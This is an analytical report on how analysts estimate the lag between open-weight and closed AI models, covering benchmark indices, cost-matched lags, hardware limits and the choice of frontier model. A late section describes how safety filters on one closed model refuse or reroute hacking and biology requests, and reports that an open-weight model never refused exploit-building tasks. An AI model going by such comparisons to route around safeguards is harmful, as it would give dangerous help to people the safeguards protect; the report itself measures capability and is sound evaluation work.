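Epoch AI had also changed how it scores models' settings. In October, it scored GPT-5 separately at medium and high effort, but by May it gave GPT-5 one score for all settings. Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* reported that the index now uses each model's strongest result. This change could have raised o3's score, but only if o3 gained more from it than GPT-5 did.

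A uniform stretch would not change the order of the models, so it would not change any lag counted back from one model to another. But the refit also put o3, from April 2025, above the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been ahead in October. If only these two models are compared, the lag for an open-weight model exactly at Gemini's level is now counted from o3 instead of Gemini, which adds about two months.

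Comparing scores across the two tables causes a different error. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, scores 146.5 in the May table, slightly below o3. An analyst who compared that score with o3's from October would conclude that V3.2 was more than two points ahead of o3.

Score gaps are even less comparable across fits. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported an average gap of about 7 points and a lag of three months. In May 2026, it reported a gap of 8 points and a lag of four months. It had described the 7-point gap as similar to the distance from o3 to GPT-5, but that distance is only 2.7 points on the May scale. Readers therefore cannot tell from the two gaps whether open-weight models had fallen further behind.

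### New versions and a separate index for progress

Artificial Analysis held back updates to its index during several major releases to keep it stable, then issued version 4.2 on 4 September (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 4.2 removed GPQA Diamond, which models had saturated, added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, and gave more weight to tests with hidden questions. Three days later, version 4.3 replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA and upgraded Terminal-Bench (Artificial Analysis, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*).

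Version 5 followed on 27 October and had a much larger effect on the comparison with open-weight models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the score gap had widened from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released, scored 46. The best models with released weights scored 32, below even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5.

Most of the 12 points come from three science and general-knowledge tests that were new or revised in version 5 (own calculation, from the scores of 27 October 2026):

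| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Weight | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 34% | 15% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 37% | 10% | 3.1 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 61% | 45% | 10% | 1.6 points |

Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so the 12-point gap on the index would mislead a company that wants a model for terminal work. The gap's jump from 3 to 12 points also doesn't show that open-weight models lost ground in October, because the index's publisher had changed the tests.

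The new version separates current models better but makes the lag harder to measure over time, because older models need scores on the new tests before anyone can say when closed models first reached a given level. Artificial Analysis launched its Progress Index alongside version 5 to track models on one continuous scale. Raschka chose it for that reason, to compare releases from May 2024 to December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on that index in December, 31 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Those 31 points are not comparable to the 12 points on the Intelligence Index.

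### Choosing tests for each era

Cloutier and colleagues reject the idea of one continuous scale and use different tests for different periods. They divide the history of language models into an early period of scaling, a reasoning era that began with o1-preview, and the current era of agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. They chose the tests for each era by personal taste and popularity.

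Within each era, the index scales the results on each test so that the best is 100, then averages the tests with equal weights. The first era's tests covered school mathematics, short programming problems, trivia and multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, and Llama-2-70B, then a leading open-weight model, scored 39.9. Open-weight models closed that gap in July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B scored 86.

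This scaling gives extra influence to tests on which even the best model does badly. If the best result is 50%, each percentage point becomes two points after scaling. If the best result is 95%, it becomes about one.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each era. The evidence for the latest halving depends on the starting model. They begin the agent era with Claude Opus 4.5, and measured from that model, the time fell by 44%, from 8.5 months to 4.8. Measured from GPT-5.2, which came out less than three weeks later and scored higher on their tests, it fell by only 29%, to six months (own calculations, from the figures of 21 August 2026).

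The method does not require testing old models on new benchmarks, but its scores from different eras cannot be compared. A fitted scale allows that comparison by using models that have results on both old and new tests, but it relies on the assumption that school mathematics and long programming tasks measure the same underlying ability.

### An index for cybersecurity alone

An analyst can also narrow an index to one subject. In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI keeps the general index's estimates of each benchmark's difficulty and slope, then re-estimates each model's capability using only its scores in that subject. It requires at least two benchmarks in the subject, half the minimum for the general index, so these capability estimates can be noisier.

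The cybersecurity version also includes tests from outside the general index. An earlier edition, in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measured how well a model builds exploits. It put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend.

Barry used this index to find a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026. That is two to three months longer than Epoch AI's general average of four months. Some of the difference may come from timing, because the general figure averages the first months of 2026, while the cybersecurity figure describes one model in October.

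CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are a cleaner test because they cover one model at one time. CAISI fitted one scale to all its tests and another to its cybersecurity tests, and found a lag of about six months overall and four in cybersecurity. Open-weight models are therefore not always further behind in cybersecurity than in general. The comparison depends on the model and on whether the index contains four cybersecurity tests, as CAISI's does, or a larger set dominated by exploits.

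### The dispute over CAISI's tests

On DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old when CAISI evaluated V4 Pro. CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. CAISI is part of the US government, and a long lag for a Chinese company's model makes American limits on chip exports look more effective. DeepSeek has an interest in showing a short lag, and it chose the tests in its own report.

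CAISI's main defence is that it committed to its suite of tests in advance, so it could not have dropped the ones on which V4 Pro did well. This is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking results, but the suite itself may still have been an unfair choice, because CAISI could have known from earlier models which subjects Chinese developers found hard.

CAISI gave each of its five subjects equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test it reported. If ARC-AGI-2 was also the only one in the fit, it counted as much as all the mathematics tests together. V4 Pro scored 46% on it, compared with 63% for Opus 4.6. In a plain average of the five subjects, V4 Pro is 7.7 points below Opus 4.6. Without abstract reasoning, the gap shrinks by about 30%, to 5.3 points (own calculations, from CAISI's table of 1 May 2026).

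Outsiders cannot check two of the tests, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, because they are not public, and CAISI had not yet published a full description of PortBench. But the widest gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, 39 points, was on CTF-Archive, which is public, so the private tests do not explain the whole result.

CAISI is unlikely to have made a basic error in running the Chinese models. It used the settings that DeepSeek recommended and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA Diamond. For GLM-5.2, it reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics test. But these checks cover short questions, and the widest gaps were mostly on long tasks with software tools, where the surrounding software and the token limit also affect the score. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' for these reasons. It used the same software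 and limits for every model, which is fair in one sense, but a setup can still suit some models better than others.

CAISI also changed the suite between its two evaluations, dropping abstract reasoning and adding ExploitBench to the cybersecurity tests by July. GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 Pro on seven of the eight tests that CAISI reported for both models, and seven points higher on the eighth, CTF-Archive. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, released in December. The change of tests may account for some of that four-month difference, so the fall in CAISI's estimate of the lag from eight months to six is weak evidence that Chinese developers were catching up.

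## Matching the best score or matching it at similar cost

A model's score also depends on how much the tester spends. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis ran Claude Opus 5.5 at different effort settings, which control how long the model reasons before it answers. It scored 35 on the Intelligence Index at low effort, for $0.98 per task, and 58 at maximum effort, for $10.04. The best open-weight models scored 32 at maximum effort, which put them 26 points behind Opus 5.5 at maximum effort but 3 points behind it at low effort.

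Most published lag estimates compare the best scores, regardless of what it costs to achieve them. This comparison suits a defender who wants to know when a well-funded attacker could first have a capability. A company with a fixed budget cares more about when an open-weight model offers the same quality for the same money, and that delay can be much shorter.

### How spending raises a score

Effort settings have a larger effect on harder tests. When Artificial Analysis moved from version 4.3 of its index to version 5, the difference between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest settings grew from 20 points to 29. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it grew from 10 to 20.

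A tester can also give a model more attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has an 83% chance of solving the task at least once in five attempts. In practice, the extra attempts help only if a person or a program can identify the right answer.

The last setting is the token budget, the limit at which the tester stops a run. A model that would have solved a task just after the limit gets no credit for it. CAISI allowed 1 million weighted tokens for its PortBench and CTF-Archive tasks and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified.

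A larger token budget does not necessarily change the lag, because it can help both open-weight and closed models. When AISI raised the limit on its short hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same closed models as before.

### A record at thousands of dollars per puzzle

The best-known example of an expensive record is from December 2024, when the ARC Prize Foundation tested an unreleased preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much compute. At the prices ARC Prize has used since December 2025, the two results cost $26 and $4,560 per puzzle. People had solved such puzzles for about $5 each.

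The preview never had its own price, so these costs are based on the prices of other models. ARC Prize first estimated about $3,000 per puzzle for the expensive run. *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reported that the estimate then rose to about $30,000. ARC Prize had switched to the prices of o1-pro, an expensive OpenAI model. It later switched to the prices of o3-pro, which lowered the estimate for the same run by about 85%.

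Such revisions can determine whether a result qualifies for a leaderboard. ARC Prize's public leaderboard had a spending limit of $10,000, and the cheaper run, which scored 75.7%, qualified. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* gives the original cost of a similar run on 400 public puzzles as $6,677. ARC Prize's table now lists that run at $66,772, apparently left over from the o1-pro prices. At those prices, the 75.7% run would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit (own calculation, from the table as revised in December 2025).

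With no spending limit, open-weight models have to match a December 2024 score of 87.5% on this test. A limit of $100 per puzzle lowers the score to match to 75.7%, and a limit of $10 excludes the preview. An analyst could measure a separate lag for each case.

The o3 that OpenAI later released scored much lower, with 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort in ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At high effort it often failed to return an answer, so ARC Prize did not rank that setting. OpenAI said the released version could not use as much computing as the preview. But it was also a different model, and the preview had trained on 75% of the public ARC-AGI training puzzles, so the drop does not show how much of the record came from spending alone.

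### The cost-matched lag

The cost-matched lag adds a spending limit to the usual definition. For a score *s* and a limit of *c* dollars per task,

lag(*s*, *c*) = date the first open-weight model reached *s* for at most *c* − date the first closed model reached *s* for at most *c*

This lag equals the ordinary lag when the cost limit is very high, but it can be negative when the limit is low, which means that an open-weight model was the first to reach the score within that limit.

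In the earlier example with invented models, C3 was the first closed model to reach a score of 60, on 1 September, and O2 was the first open-weight model to do so, on 1 November. Suppose C3 costs $8 per task and O2 costs $1, and a new closed model, C4, reaches 60 for $1 on 15 December. The lag is then two months with a limit of $8 per task, but minus six weeks with a limit of $1. If C3's developer had cut the cost of C3 to $1 on 1 October, the lag at the $1 limit would be one month, so the analyst needs a history of prices as well as release dates.

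A spending limit can also count against open-weight models. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, cost $10.57 per task on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. It cost more than Claude Opus 4.8 but was also rated higher, at 1543 against 1347. A limit of $10 per task would have excluded Kimi K3, then the second-best model on the test.

### The same model, 45 times cheaper or about the same price

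AISI and CAISI each published a cost comparison alongside their lag, but did not combine the two into a cost-matched lag. AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models solved every time:

| Open-weight model | Cost per task | Closed model | Cost per task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | 45 |

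The ratios are own calculations from AISI's July 2026 figures.

CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, and found a much smaller difference. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved. It left out ARC-AGI-2, where it had no usable result for GPT-5.4 mini, and PortBench, because its cost method could not handle partial scores.

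The choice of closed model probably explains most of the difference between these results. AISI looked for the closed models closest to V4 Pro in hacking ability and found an expensive one. CAISI wanted a fair price comparison, so it removed every US model that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini was left.

GPT-5.4 mini came out in March 2026, about five weeks before V4 Pro. CAISI estimates a delay of eight months, counting from GPT-5, so the delay at similar cost looks far shorter than the delay regardless of cost.

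At similar cost, the lag may even be negative. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.4 mini scored 51 points below V4 Pro. If a closed model must score at least as high as V4 Pro, GPT-5.4 mini does not qualify, and CAISI found no closed model that had reached V4 Pro's level at its price. If a score that is not significantly lower is enough, GPT-5.4 mini just qualifies, because the uncertainty in the difference is about 54 points (own calculation from CAISI's table of 1 May 2026, treating the two errors as independent).

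The true figure could also be longer than five weeks, because CAISI filtered by price per token. A closed model with expensive tokens may need so few of them that it costs no more per task, so the filter could have removed an older closed model that was just as good a match for V4 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra cost about the same to run on coding tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol. Its tokens were 2.5 times as expensive, but it used a third as many.

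The comparison is good evidence that V4 Pro offered buyers little they could not already get from a closed developer at a similar price. It is weak evidence about technical ability, since a low price may reflect a thin profit margin. It also does not shorten the warning time for defenders, because an attacker willing to pay for GPT-5 could have had that capability eight months earlier.

### Converting a saving into months

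Analysts can convert a cost saving into time if they know how fast prices fall. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score falls about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, a model that is *k* times cheaper has a saving worth

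months = 12 × ln(*k*) / ln(13)

GLM-5.2's 2.5-fold saving over Opus 4.6 equals about 4 months of price decline, and V4 Pro's 45-fold saving over Opus 4.5 equals about 18 months.

An analyst could then subtract these months from the ordinary lag. GLM-5.2 came out four months after Opus 4.6, so its lag at matched cost would be about zero. V4 Pro came out five months after Opus 4.5, which would put it 13 months ahead of closed models.

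The second result is hard to believe. It implies that no closed model would offer Opus 4.5's hacking ability at V4 Pro's price until about May 2027. Yet GPT-5.4 mini was already on sale when V4 Pro came out. The two models cost a similar amount to run on CAISI's tests, and both scored 32% on CAISI's own hacking test.

The calculation is probably wrong because it assumes that Opus 4.5 was the cheapest closed model at its level. Developers sell their largest models at high prices, and a smaller model may do the same job for much less. The first result has the same weakness, because AISI found that GPT-5.3-Codex performed about as well as Opus 4.6 but published no cost for it.

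The conversion also assumes a steady fall in prices, at a rate that applies to hacking as well as to mathematics and chess. Roodman and Bye themselves found that the rate differs by subject and slows with time. The cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Other studies give different rates again. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a fall of only 3.2-fold a year on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, while *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* estimates that costs on a coding test, Aider Polyglot, halve about every 2.4 months. The table below gives the value of the two savings under each assumption (own calculations, from AISI's July 2026 costs):

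| Assumed price decline | GLM-5.2's saving | V4 Pro's saving |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold a year (AIME 2024) | 9 months | 39 months |
| 7-fold a year (slowest of the game puzzles) | 6 months | 23 months |
| 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye's average) | 4 months | 18 months |
| 19-fold a year (fastest of the mathematics tests) | 4 months | 15 months |
| Halving every 2.4 months (Aider Polyglot) | 3 months | 13 months |
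| 75-fold a year, slowing evenly to 4.7-fold after two years | 3 months | 13 months |

The last row probably fits best, since both Opus models were at or near the frontier in hacking when they came out. It suggests that the steady 13-fold rate overstates the value of V4 Pro's saving by about five months.

Roodman and Bye's trend also tracks the cheapest model, whether open-weight or closed. If some of those models were open-weight, the price of closed models alone may have fallen more slowly, in which case the savings would equal more months of price decline.

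### Prices and budgets that mislead

The price a developer advertises can differ from the cost of running its model. AISI compared models using the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open-weight models through other companies, and it warns that real computing costs may vary. A closed model's price can include a large profit margin, or investors may be subsidizing it. Anyone with the hardware can directly measure the cost of running an open-weight model.

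Advertised prices also change quickly. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on its simulated company network cost $1.19 with V4 Pro. At the prices CAISI had listed two months earlier, the same run would have cost at least $1.45, even with the largest discount on every token (own calculation). AISI must have used lower prices than CAISI, which may explain part of the difference between their comparisons. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, according to Mozilla. If V4 Pro's total cost had risen 4.6-fold, its saving over Opus 4.5 would have shrunk from 45-fold to about 10-fold. At the steady rate, those savings correspond to 18 and 11 months.

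Discounts matter most in long tasks, where a model rereads the same material at every step. Developers cache this repeated input and charge less for it. In CAISI's price list, V4 Pro cost more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input, but about a fifth as much for cached input. Which model is cheaper can therefore depend on how often the model has to reread its earlier work during a task.

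Counting only the tokens a model writes misses much of the cost. Kimi K3 wrote about 120,000 tokens per AA-Briefcase task. At $15 per million tokens, that accounts for $1.80 of the $10.57 cost per task (own calculation, from the figures of 21 July 2026). Most of the rest presumably went on input, which the model had to process over an average of 83 turns. Claude Fable 5 averaged 67 turns and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 50.

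Two models can generate similar numbers of tokens at very different costs. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 used 43,000 tokens per task at a cost of $0.46, while V4 Pro used 37,000 at a cost of $0.05.

Runs with the same token limit can also differ greatly in cost. A 100-million-token run cost $1.19 with V4 Pro and about $85 with either Opus model, so one Opus run cost as much as about 71 V4 Pro runs. AISI's results do not show whether V4 Pro would have got further with that many attempts.

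Both institutes compared costs only on tasks the two models could solve. This makes the comparison fair in one respect, but it leaves out failed attempts, which customers also pay for. ARC Prize found that o3's wrong answers tended to use more tokens than its right ones. A cheap model that fails more often may therefore save less than AISI's and CAISI's figures suggest.

A spending limit also has to be tied to a specific version of the test. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists a cost of $1.67 per task on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index. The cost was $3.26 in late September and $6.24 on version 5 a month later, with the same list price per token. A limit of $5 would have included the model in September and excluded it in October.

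### Cheap closed models

The most serious mistake is to compare an open-weight model only with closed flagships. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) put GPT-6.1 Sol one point below GPT-6 Astra at less than a quarter of its cost per task. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Sol had matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost, two and a half months after Artificial Analysis' first results for GPT-6 Astra. If prices fell 13-fold a year, a drop that large would take about nine months (own calculation).

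An open-weight model that matched GPT-6 Astra in November at a fifth of its cost would still have cost more than GPT-6.2 Sol. Tabarrok (2026) argues for this reason in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten closed developers less than it appears. Frontier models are improving, and the cost of any given level of performance is also falling.

Artificial Analysis's comparisons support this argument, at least for late 2026. In June, GLM-5.2 had the lowest cost per task of any model at its level. By November, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta made all the models that offered the best score for their cost. A buyer with any budget could therefore do at least as well with a model from one of those three companies as with one from DeepSeek, Zhipu or Moonshot. This does not give a cost-matched lag, because closed models first became this cheap on different dates for different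 scores.

### A limit on hardware

Some users care less about the price per task than about whether a model will run on their own computer. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag for open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The best of these matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA Diamond and 12.4 on LM Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer.

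This limit applies to one side only. The closed models could use any amount of hardware, so the result is not a cost-matched lag.

The memory on an RTX 5090 limits the size of model it can run. Epoch AI assumed that users compress a model's weights to about half a byte per parameter, which lets the card hold a model with about 40 billion parameters, compared with GLM-5.2's 744 billion. The card also needs memory for the text the model is working on, and Epoch AI allowed for about 8,000 tokens. It noted that reasoning models could average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would increase the memory needed for text from about 6.6 to 15 gibibytes. The card could then hold a model with only about 25 billion parameters (own calculation, from Epoch AI's 2025 assumptions). That would exclude EXAONE 4.0 32B, which had the highest GPQA Diamond score of the small models Epoch AI listed.

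Users can get around the limit by moving part of a model into ordinary memory or compressing it further, though this somewhat reduces speed or quality. Epoch AI expected these workarounds to shorten the lag modestly. In September 2026, the best model that ran on one server still scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's index, and the best that ran on one graphics processor scored 23 points below.

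## Which closed model counts as the frontier

yaroslavvb's tracker gives GLM-5.2 a lag of 3.4 months, measured from the release of GPT-5.4, the first closed model to match GLM-5.2's score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. But when GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, the best closed model was Claude Fable 5, which had been released a week earlier and scored 60. The week between their releases is not a lag, because GLM-5.2 scored nine points lower than Fable 5. The lag at 60 runs from Fable 5's release until an open-weight model reaches that score.

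An analyst can choose from at least five kinds of closed model, which suit different questions:

| Closed model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The first on public sale to reach the open-weight model's score | How long did customers have to buy this quality from a closed developer? |
| The best on sale today | How much better a model can a customer buy? |
| One that only selected users can reach | How long have vetted defenders had this capability to themselves? |
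| A high-compute version | When could someone with plenty of money first get this capability? |
| One that a developer has finished but not released | How far apart are the laboratories? |

The top score among models on sale can also fall, because developers sometimes withdraw models. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Its customers lost their best option, but the frontier did not drop, because it is the highest score so far.

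### Four possible lags for DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1's weights on 20 January 2025. OpenAI had launched or announced reasoning models on four dates in the months before, which gives four possible lags:

| Closed model | Date | Days before R1 | Had R1 matched it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 130 | on some tests |
| o1, launch | 5 December 2024 | 46 | DeepSeek used the later version for comparison |
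| o1, API version | 17 December 2024 | 34 | in competition mathematics, but not in science |
| o3, announcement | 20 December 2024 | 31 | no |

The 34-day figure is based on scores in DeepSeek's own report. On the mathematics competition AIME 2024, R1 scored 79.8% and o1's API version scored 79.2%. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, R1 trailed o1, 71.5% to 75.7%. DeepSeek had therefore caught up with o1 in mathematics within five weeks, but not in science.

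Raschka gets 130 days by counting back from R1 to the first public closed model that scored at least as high. The date fits o1-preview, which means o1-preview matched or beat R1 on that index. His figure is therefore compatible with what Cloutier and colleagues found on different tests, that DeepSeek needed an updated R1 to catch o1-preview.

R1 was behind o3. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, even the updated R1 from May 2025 scored 142.2, compared with 142.8 for o1 and 147.3 for the o3 that OpenAI eventually released. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, scored 148.2, so open-weight models took at most 286 days from o3's public release to pass it (own calculation from the May 2026 table). In January 2025, someone counting from OpenAI's newest announcement would have put DeepSeek one month behind, but open-weight models may have taken more than nine months to pass o3 after its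 release.

### High-compute versions

Some developers sell versions of their models that use much more computing power per answer, such as OpenAI's Pro models and Google's Deep Think. Epoch AI scores three of OpenAI's Pro models alongside the ordinary ones:

| Model | Release | Ordinary version | Pro version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.7 | 154.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.1 | 157.7 |
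| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.2 | 159.4 |

Suppose an open-weight model scores 157. GPT-5.5 was the first ordinary closed model to reach that score, but GPT-5.4 Pro reached it seven weeks earlier. At a score of 156, counting Pro models doesn't change the lag, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is an ordinary version despite its name, had already reached 156.6 in February.

Counting Pro models lengthens the lag by seven or eight weeks over about a third of the score range between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and by about 18 days on average over the whole range (own calculations, from the May 2026 table). Even that increase is uncertain, since the margin of uncertainty around each score is about ten points wide in total and the Pro models gained less than two points.

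An analyst who leaves Pro models out for being too expensive should also think twice about running the open-weight model at its maximum effort.

### Models for selected users

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced the restricted Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's score of 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was below both of theirs, so its lag depends on which of the two the analyst counts from:

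| Closed models counted | First to reach 160 | Date | GLM-5.3's lag on 23 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public only | GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 183 days |
| Public and restricted | Mythos Preview | 7 April | 199 days |
| Internal as well | early Mythos Preview | 24 February | 241 days |

The lags are this report's own calculations, based on the scores of 23 October 2026. The last row is the least certain. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation, gives 24 February as the day an early version went into internal use. Epoch AI describes an early version as very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, but that may be a different version, and nobody has published a score of 160 for either.

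Counting Mythos Preview, the restricted model, adds only 16 days to the estimated lag because OpenAI soon began selling GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step network attack in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two. No model before Mythos Preview had completed it.

The choice matters far more on ExploitBench, where models try to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In CAISI's July table, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and the best public model, GPT-5.5, scored 40.7%. A month later, Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, according to Baptista and Chen.

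If restricted models count, a closed model had reached GLM-5.3's score 129 days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. If restricted models are excluded, no closed model in CAISI's table had reached that score, and the open-weight model was ahead (own calculation, from the table of 8 July 2026). This reversal is probably exaggerated, because CAISI and Z.ai ran the test separately and CAISI's table leaves out newer public models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai also planned to hold back the weights for two more weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

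Counting a restricted model also changes how long the current lead looks likely to last. Epoch AI estimated that in cybersecurity, the restricted Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (90% range: 3 to 13 months) and the public GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). If open-weight models follow the old trend, defenders should expect them to take roughly four months longer to match Mythos Preview than to match GPT-5.5, though the ranges overlap.

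Mythos Preview's effect on a general index is harder to estimate. Anthropic (2026) scored the model on an in-house version of Epoch AI's index, built on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. *Over eight months of progress in two* uses these scores to argue that the company had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. If that is right, leaving the model out could considerably shorten the estimated lag on a general index. But Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, so an analyst cannot add Mythos Preview to Epoch AI's table and calculate the lag from there.

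The problem has not gone away with newer models. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted organizations too, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### Safeguards on or off

One underlying model can have both a public and a restricted version. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. In Fable 5, filters screen each request for subjects such as hacking and biology. Flagged requests get either a refusal or an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

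Testers treat these system-level safeguards differently. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the safeguards off, but left in place any refusals that developers had trained into the models. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 as customers would use it and included the answers from Opus 4.8, which replaced Fable 5 on about 8% of tasks.

The testing company Vals AI published Fable 5's scores in two ways, and the difference is very large on some tests:

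| Test | With answers from Opus 4.8 | With refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index, overall | 75.14% | 74.92% |

On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. Under the stricter count, it scored below the 71.5% that DeepSeek had reported for R1 about a year and a half earlier. This result is useful to a chemist assessing the service, but it is almost no help in estimating how far behind open-weight developers are.

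Counting Fable 5's refusals as failures shortens the lag only at scores that Fable 5 would otherwise have been the first closed model to reach. If another closed model had already reached the score, the lag stays the same.

CAISI's choice is better for comparing capabilities, since anyone can run an open-weight model without outside filters. But the public cannot use the closed models it describes. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks. Whatever the measured lag, a person without special access could therefore get more hacking help from a weaker open-weight model than from Fable 5.

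Scores measured with safeguards on are also hard to compare over time. Anthropic can adjust its filters, which could change Fable 5's score even if the model stays the same.

### Models that nobody outside can use

Epoch AI acknowledges that its four-month estimate may be too short because leading closed labs "do not always release their most capable models". Its table lists one unreleased system, Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, but without a score.

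If a closed developer reached a given level privately before any public model did, the true date is earlier than the one in the estimate. Public lags are for this reason usually lower bounds on the distance between laboratories. Open-weight developers also hold models back, however, so the full relation is

distance between laboratories = public lag + closed developer's delay − open-weight developer's delay

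where each delay runs from the day the developer first had the capability to the day the public got it.

If the early Mythos Preview had reached GLM-5.3's level by 24 February, the closed side's delay was 58 days, ending with the release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Z.ai planned to withhold GLM-5.3's weights for 14 days after announcing the model, and must have had it for some time before that. If Z.ai had finished the model on the day of the announcement, the gap between the laboratories would be 44 days longer than the public lag (own calculation). Each additional day that Z.ai had the model before announcing it reduces that difference by one day. The public lag is a lower bound on the gap between laboratories only if closed developers wait longer than open-weight ones. That seems likely at present, but outsiders rarely know either delay.

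Whether the frontier includes unreleased models matters little to a company choosing a model, because it cannot buy them. It matters more to governments that want to know which laboratory is ahead, and to anyone who expects developers to use their unreleased models to build the next ones.

### Open or closed, Chinese or American

CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, whether open or closed. It counts a model as frontier if it is more capable than every earlier model from the same country. The open-weight lag is a different measure, but it can look like an estimate of how far China is behind because the best open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese and the best closed ones American.

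Models from the summer and autumn of 2025 show why the two comparisons differ. The table gives their scores on Epoch AI's index, as of May 2026:

| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| United States | GPT-5, August: 150.0 | gpt-oss-120b, August: 140.8 |
| China | Qwen3-Max, September: 144.9 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July: 145.8 |

OpenAI released both American models within two days of each other, and the open-weight one scored nine points lower. Alibaba made both Chinese models, which scored nearly the same, although Qwen3-Max's score is very uncertain. The American disadvantage in open-weight models is therefore weak evidence of what American developers could build.

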